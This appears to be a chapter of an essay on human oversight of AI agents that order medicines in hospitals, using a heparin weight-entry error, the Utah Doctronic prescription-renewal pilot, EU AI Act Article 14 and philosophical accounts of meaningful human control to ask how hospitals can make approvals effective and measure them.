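Under bounded delegation (level A3), where nobody approves each case, the simplest limit is a maximum dose. If the ordering software refuses any heparin bolus above 10,000 units, it blocks the order for 12,320 units even if the prescriber and the nurse have both approved it and nobody has noticed that the weight is wrong.

The cap has a cost, because

80 units/kg × 125 kg = 10,000 units.

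A patient who actually weighs more than 125 kg needs a larger dose than the cap allows, so the software has to send that patient's order to a person.

The cap also misses the same typing error in a smaller patient. Someone who weighs 50 kg weighs 110 lb. If a member of staff types 110 into the kilogram field, the agent orders

80 units/kg × 110 kg = 8,800 units,

which is 2.2 times the correct dose of 4,000 units and well under the cap. The software would release the overdose for any patient below about 57 kg. Lowering the cap to 8,000 units would protect patients down to about 45 kg, but would also block correct orders for everyone over 100 kg.

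A rule that compares the new weight with the last one in the record catches the error at any body size, if there is an earlier weight. The table shows how these two rules and a bedside barcode scan cover different mistakes.

| Mistake | 10,000-unit cap | Comparison with last weight | Barcode scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg patient recorded as 154 kg | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
| 50 kg patient recorded as 110 kg | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
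| Nurse picks up the wrong vial | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| Right dose, but the patient has started bleeding | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The scan only compares the drug and the patient with the order, so it misses an order based on a wrong weight. It would have caught the vecuronium, because the doctor had ordered midazolam. To catch the bleeding, somebody has to look at the patient, or chart the bleeding so that another rule can hold the drug.

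There is better evidence for barcode scanning than for compulsory double checks, which made no clear difference in Westbrook's study of a Sydney hospital. In the best-known study of scanning, at a teaching hospital in Boston, nurses on units with scanners made substantially fewer errors in giving medicines. The study was not randomised, so other changes on the wards could explain part of the improvement. Researchers have also seen nurses get round the scanners by scanning spare copies of patients' wristbands kept away from the bedside, which defeats the check on the patient's identity.

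### Evidence before authority

Limits on an AI system's authority need a justification, and someone has to notice when it no longer holds. Liu and Liu propose two documents for this purpose. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the site where the system will be used and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds the action, moves the system down a level or suspends it.

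For the heparin drip, the scope might allow rate changes of up to 10% for adults with a blood test from the past six hours. The safety case might rest on 2,000 changes that nurses had reviewed on the same wards. If the laboratory link failed, the agent would go back to asking for approval. These details are invented, and the proposal is untested. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether it is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care.

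### Delegation in practice: the Utah trial

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, limits Doctronic's AI to renewing about 190 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a prescription network for a newer version of the prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

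The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that patients take for clots in the lung. Renewing an unchanged dose is less risky than ordering a new one, but that dose can become wrong, for example if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated. The AI has to ask about new illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests, but this helps only if the patient knows the answers.

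Under the agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they are sent and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts give different figures. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug rather than 250 patients, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the second phase will check only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, so some differences may reflect later changes.

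By August 2026, seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had not accepted, and the share that at least one physician found appropriate rose from 91% to 97%. The second review could not lower that figure, because it left out the renewals the first physician had accepted. Physicians also thought that 31% of the cases the AI escalated did not need escalation. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

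An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The absence of incidents proves little at this scale, because even if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.5%.

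Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could spare patients unnecessary delays, but the first-phase results come from the more cautious version. Under a safety-case approach, a system tuned to approve more should go back to review before release until it has its own results.

Monthly sampling would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a fault affects one renewal in 200 and the AI handles 1,000 a month. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals, and the chance that it includes even one faulty renewal is

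1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%.

With a 10% sample, the chance is 39%, and the physician still has to recognise the fault. The agreement adds an automated review of every patient conversation, but an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the first AI.

### Who can withdraw the authority

The state or the company can end the Doctronic agreement at any time, for any reason. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory. The state has since formed a working group with the board and removed one drug from the list according to its slides, or two according to HealthDay.

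Later agreements are tighter in some respects. August AI's list of about 148 medicines starts with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nolla Health, which prescribes acne creams, may move to the next phase only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and the AI has missed no case that it should have escalated immediately. Holland & Knight also report that two physicians review each Nolla prescription in the first phase, although HealthDay mentions only one. If Holland & Knight are right, Utah does have a two-person check on AI prescriptions, but it covers one of the least dangerous groups of drugs an AI could prescribe.

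A hospital ward needs a much faster way to withdraw an AI agent's authority than an agreement between a state and a company does. If the agent starts raising heparin rates for no clear reason at three in the morning, the nurse on duty should be able to put it back under case-by-case approval immediately, without needing a committee or a second person to agree. Restoring its authority can wait until the day staff have found out what went wrong.

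## Whether approval amounts to meaningful human oversight

Hospitals and lawmakers often treat an approval as proof of human control because a qualified person made the final decision. Whether they are right depends on what oversight requires. A nurse who puts an AI agent back under case-by-case approval changes what it can do, but it is less clear that she oversees anything when she approves a single heparin order. The most careful accounts of oversight come from philosophers, lawyers and psychologists who were thinking about AI in general, or about weapons and cars, so applying them to heparin approvals takes some interpretation.

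### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and give four conditions for a person to be able to do that. Causal power means that the person can change the outcome, so if a nurse refuses to approve a drug, the patient does not get it. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which severe lack of sleep can prevent. Fitting intentions means that she wants to stop bad orders and is not mainly trying to clear a queue.

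These conditions cover most of what a gate needs from its approvers. Shared credentials are harder to fit under them because Sterz and colleagues assume it is clear who the overseer is. Each condition is also a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues call oversight effective when it is effective enough for its context, but they do not specify how effective that must be.

They also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. The "Reject" button was also a pseudo-option in the office workflows that went ahead after someone pressed it. An unattractive option still counts as real. By that standard, a nurse whose refusal would leave a clot untreated for hours has a real option to refuse, but expecting her to use it often would be unwise.

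*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the overseer's job. It argues that a stimulating task helps people stay attentive and that a satisfying role makes them more likely to want to do it well. An approver who sees one bad order in every 200 has a job that is neither stimulating nor satisfying.

### Control by the whole system

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask whether people and machines together are under human control, not only whether one overseer is effective. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

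Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, one image classifier separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results because most of the wolf pictures had snow, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The heparin agent has a similar fault. It calculates the dose from the number in the weight field, which usually matches the patient's weight. Two approvers who only repeat its arithmetic will not catch a wrong entry. But if one of them reads the scale, that approver stops the order when the entry is wrong. The agent and its approvers together then track the patient's weight, even though the agent alone does not.

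Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A hospital could easily end up in the same position. The agent's engineers may know that it accepts any weight and assume that the approvers will catch mistakes, while the approvers assume that the agent would flag an absurd weight. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, even though two people have approved the order.

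On this account, approval isn't always necessary for control either. Someone can exercise control well before an action, for instance by setting limits that they understand. Some critics of autonomous weapons disagree, and insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not accept that as a general rule, but they also doubt that following official procedures is enough, because commanders may not be able to assess everything the procedures require them to. A medicines committee would have the same problem if it signed off an agent's dose limits without understanding how the agent gets the patient's weight.

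They also suggest redesigning the surroundings so that a machine encounters fewer situations it can't handle, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A hospital could buy scales that display only kilograms, which would do more to prevent an error like the 154 than having more people check the number on a screen.

The two accounts seem to disagree about a nurse who could have read the scale but didn't bother. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, self-control and sufficient knowledge of their situation. Taken literally, this means that a nurse who approves in two seconds knows too little to be responsible, which cannot be right if the scale was next to the bed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by asking whether a person understood or was in a position to understand. They also trace responsibility back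 to earlier choices, such as a driver's choice to drink before becoming too drunk to control the car. Sterz and colleagues' use of the word "access" suggests that they may also mean knowledge within easy reach, in which case the disagreement is mostly about wording.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

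- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The law qualifies the list with "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every item in full. Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of this list with their four conditions. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system corresponds to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the list. They also noted that the list mentions understanding the system's output but never its input. This gap is serious for the heparin order, because 12,320 units is the correct output for a weight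 of 154 kg. A court might decide that monitoring for anomalies includes noticing an implausible weight, but the text does not make this clear.

Article 14 does require two people for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not apply to medicine, so European law does not require a second approver for an AI agent's heparin order. Its wording is still worth borrowing because each person must verify the match separately, which is much closer to an independent double check than to two signatures.

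The general oversight rules will probably cover an agent that orders heparin, though not for some time. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, and Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expects the vast majority of AI medical devices to meet that test. A recent amendment exempts non-safety functions such as user assistance and automation, unless their failure would endanger health. Heparin ordering is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption because its failure could harm patients.

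The EU AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The details for medicine may change again before then. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the medical device rules, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices. The reform is still under negotiation.

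Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers can do. A hospital could give its approvers a good screen, training on automation bias and a stop button, and the approvers might still miss most wrong orders. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effectively" means in Article 14.

### "They could have refused"

The reasoning that treats approval as control has two premises and a conclusion:

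1. People qualified to judge the order approved it.
2. They could have refused it.
3. Therefore, they controlled the decision.

The gate's log can support the premise about qualifications, provided that nobody shares credentials. The premise about refusal is harder to assess because "could have refused" has a weak and a strong meaning. In the weak sense, there was a working "refuse" button. In the strong sense, the approvers also had some way to find out that they should press it, and could do so without causing worse harm. The log shows only that they could have refused in the weak sense, which is not enough to support the conclusion.

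People who oversee machines seem to notice whether they have a meaningful choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how people felt, and people can feel in control when they are not. But those feelings matter for tracing, which requires someone to recognise that the outcome is their responsibility.

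In July 2013, a San Francisco hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets when he should have had one. Robert Wachter, a physician who worked at the hospital, describes the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). A doctor, not an AI agent, wrote the order, but it passed a pharmacist, a nurse and several automated checks before it reached the patient.

The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital required doses based on weight for children under 40 kg. The doctor's first order came to 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg, so the pharmacist asked her to change the order to match. She typed 160 into a field that was set to milligrams per kilogram, and the software calculated

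160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg,

which is about 38½ tablets. The software warned the doctor about an overdose, and she dismissed the warning. The pharmacist dismissed one too and approved the order. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number was strange, but her barcode scanner confirmed that it matched the order, so she gave them to the boy. He had a seizure some hours later and survived.

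All three people were qualified, and all three could have refused in the weak sense. But the doctor thought she was ordering one tablet, so she caused the overdose without deciding to. The software followed what she had typed rather than what she meant, so in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms it failed to track her reasons. The pharmacist had asked for 160 and saw 160, and so was strongly primed to accept the order.

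The nurse is the hardest to judge. She was holding the tablets and had the best reason to doubt the order, so she came closest to being able to refuse in the strong sense. But she took the scanner's confirmation as evidence that the dose was right, when it could only show that the dose matched the order. She was also the last of the three to see the order, which made it easy to assume that the doctor and pharmacist had already ruled out anything absurd.

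The argument also needs the premise that the approvers would probably have refused the order if it had been wrong. This premise has to be about how approvers do across many orders, because people can control a decision and still get it wrong, as when a judge convicts an innocent person after a careful trial. A careful approver who misses one wrong weight may still have been in control, but someone who would have approved any weight was not. With this premise, the argument is reasonably good, and each hospital can measure whether the premise is true there.

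### Who takes the blame

There is a strong case for requiring approval even when approvers miss many errors. If a licensed clinician must sign each order, the patient's family has someone to question, and a hospital can't introduce an agent that none of its doctors would sign for. Approval also discourages careless expansion, because each additional order takes someone's time. Sterz and colleagues note that human operators have sometimes caught errors by automated systems, and suggest that people who expect to explain their actions may pay closer attention. The laboratory result that people monitor better when they expect individual feedback supports this suggestion.

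This case works only if the people who sign have some control. If they don't, the approval mainly determines who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. Sterz and colleagues report that Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight, criticised them for lack of evidence that people can do what the policies expect. Critics also worry that oversight requirements make flawed systems look acceptable. Developers often build an AI system to improve on human judgement and then rely on the same judgement to catch its mistakes.

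*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an extreme example of an organisation trusting a system over people. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, because a faulty accounting system made it appear that they had stolen money. The system was not AI, and the sub-postmasters were not approving its output, so the case is only loosely similar to an approval gate. It does show that an organisation can go on believing for a long time that hundreds of its people are thieves rather than accept that its software is wrong.

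Kahn and colleagues observe, however, that after accidents involving self-driving features, blame often falls on the software, even when drivers had misused it. American regulators found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, and that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Someone investigating an approval gate could likewise ask whether the nurse paid attention and whether the design gave her a realistic chance to.

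Professional codes can add to the pressure on staff. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics described technology as assisting, not replacing, a nurse's knowledge and skill, and held nurses accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails. This supports a nurse who overrules the agent, but a hospital's lawyer could also use it to argue that a nurse who approved 12,320 units is to blame, regardless of what the screen showed her.

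The American Medical Association (AMA) framework for AI agents has a fairer rule. Under this rule, according to Kallur, health care providers should hold each party accountable based on how much authority and control it had, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have prevented or limited the harm. The table applies a rough version of the rule to the heparin order.

| | What they could have done | What they knew or could have found out |
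|---|---|---|
| Staff member who typed 154 | Switched the scale to kilograms | The display was showing pounds |
| Maker of the agent | Made it compare new weights with old ones | Records sometimes contain the wrong units |
| Hospital | Set a maximum dose, bought kilogram-only scales | How quickly its staff approve orders |
| Prescriber | Refused the order | Earlier weights, if the screen showed them |
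| Nurse | Refused the order, weighed the patient | The patient's appearance and actual weight |

The log lists only the prescriber and the nurse as approvers, so an investigation is likely to start with them. But the hospital and the maker had months in which they could have prevented this kind of error for every patient, while the nurse had a few minutes to catch it for one. She still bears some responsibility if she had time to use the scale, but very little if she was looking after six other patients and the screen showed only a dose.

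The law can separate compensation from blame to some extent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, need only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. In principle, a legal system could therefore make the hospital or the maker pay for a patient's injury without proof that the nurse did wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that punishing people who lacked the relevant control would be unfair and hard to enforce.

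Hospitals can also discourage refusals by accident. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may stop overriding it when they can't easily explain their doubts. An authorisation step that requires a written reason for every refusal but only a tap to approve would have this effect, so refusing should take no more effort than approving.

### Evidence for approvers as well as agents

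The AMA framework offers a partial answer in its central principle, which Kallur quotes as "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers are supposed to examine an AI system's performance, safety, clinical benefit and fit with their patients, and to be stricter when failure would do more harm. An agent that refills cholesterol tablets could fairly quickly earn the right to act without case-by-case approval. One that orders heparin boluses would need much stronger evidence and might never earn that right.

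The principle is attractive because it can be applied without settling whether AI or human judgement is better in general. However, the framework as summarised does not specify how much evidence is enough. The most serious errors are also the rarest, so a hospital could give an agent more authority based on a good record that is too short to include one.

Hospitals generally assume that a qualified person can supervise an agent, but the physicians who reviewed AI-written messages missed two-thirds of the errors. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics of oversight policies want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. For a heparin gate, it would make sense to test the approvers before the hospital counts their approval as a safeguard, and to test them again later. The agent's maker has to help, because approvers cannot do well on a test if the screen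 leaves out the facts they need. A separate AMA policy calls for AI decision-support tools to give physicians information they can understand and evaluate.

An organisation's instructions for using a system also affect the results. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's procedures encouraged operators to trust the machine, while the Navy's encouraged them to trust human judgement, and serious accidents happened under both. A hospital that tells its nurses to approve unless they are certain something is wrong will get different results from one that tells them to refuse when in doubt, even with the same nurses and software. Test results are therefore valid only for the procedures in force during the test.

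### How a hospital could measure its gate

The easiest figure to get from the log is the share of orders that approvers refuse, and it is also the easiest to misread. With a again standing for the share of the agent's orders that are right, and p and f for the shares of wrong and right orders that approvers refuse,

refusal rate = (1 − a) × p + a × f.

The log gives the refusal rate, but the three quantities on the right are unknown, so very different approvers can produce the same rate. The table shows three invented wards that each handle 10,000 orders.

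| | Wrong orders | Wrong orders refused | Right orders refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.5% |
| Ward B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Ward C | 10 | 7 | 15 | 0.22% |

Approvers on Wards A and B refuse the same number of orders, but those on Ward A catch 70% of the errors and those on Ward B only 10%. Approvers on Ward C are as good as those on Ward A, but their refusal rate is less than half as high because their agent makes fewer mistakes. A manager who looked only at refusal rates would think A and B were equally safe, and might wrongly send Ward C's staff for retraining.

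A low refusal rate can therefore mean that the agent makes good decisions, that the approvers are careless, or both. A target for refusals would make things worse, since staff could meet it by refusing sound orders. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who override a system's output just to feel needed, and a target would give them another reason to do so.

A hospital can measure p directly by planting errors, which are fictitious wrong orders mixed in with the real ones. Even 20 planted errors would probably be enough to tell Ward A from Ward B, because approvers would catch about 14 on A and two on B. Checking a sample of real approved orders is much less efficient. On Ward B, staff approved 9,950 orders, of which 45 were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two wrong orders. A sample of the same size from Ward A would contain about one, and chance could easily hide the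 difference.

Reviewing refusals shows that 35 of 50 were correct on Ward A and five of 50 on Ward B. This helps to estimate f and shows how much needless delay the gate causes. It does not detect errors that nobody refused, so a ward could have an excellent record on its refusals and still miss most of the wrong orders.

The hospital should also track what happens to an order after an approver refuses it. If the agent proposes the order again and another approver releases it unchanged, the refusal had no effect, even if it was correct. If this happens often, the "refuse" button gives approvers little real power to stop an order. A software test would not reveal this problem because the button itself works.

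Reading time is useful mainly for showing that a check did not happen. Nobody can walk to the bed and read a scale in four seconds, so if most approvals take four seconds, most are given without weighing the patient. A long reading time proves much less, because the nurse may not have been reading. Comparing times between orders is more informative. If approvers spend as long on an order where the recorded weight has doubled since May as on one where it has barely changed, they are probably not looking at the weight. This is close to the test for tracking, which is whether the approvers' behaviour changes when the relevant facts do.

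These figures cannot show what an approver intended, and they will lose their value if people fear them. A nurse who thinks that a missed test error will go on her disciplinary record has good reason to refuse anything slightly unusual, which raises both p and f. The hospital could show each approver's results only to that approver and publish combined results for each ward.

The hospital should decide in advance what it will do if approvers do badly on a test with planted errors. Suppose approvers on Ward B catch two of 20. Before adding more training, the hospital should find out whether the screen shows earlier weights and whether anyone has time to use the scale. Until the result improves, the ward's safety plan should assume that the approval step stops one wrong heparin order in ten. The hospital would then have to rely on dose limits and weight comparisons, or stop the agent from proposing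 heparin on that ward.
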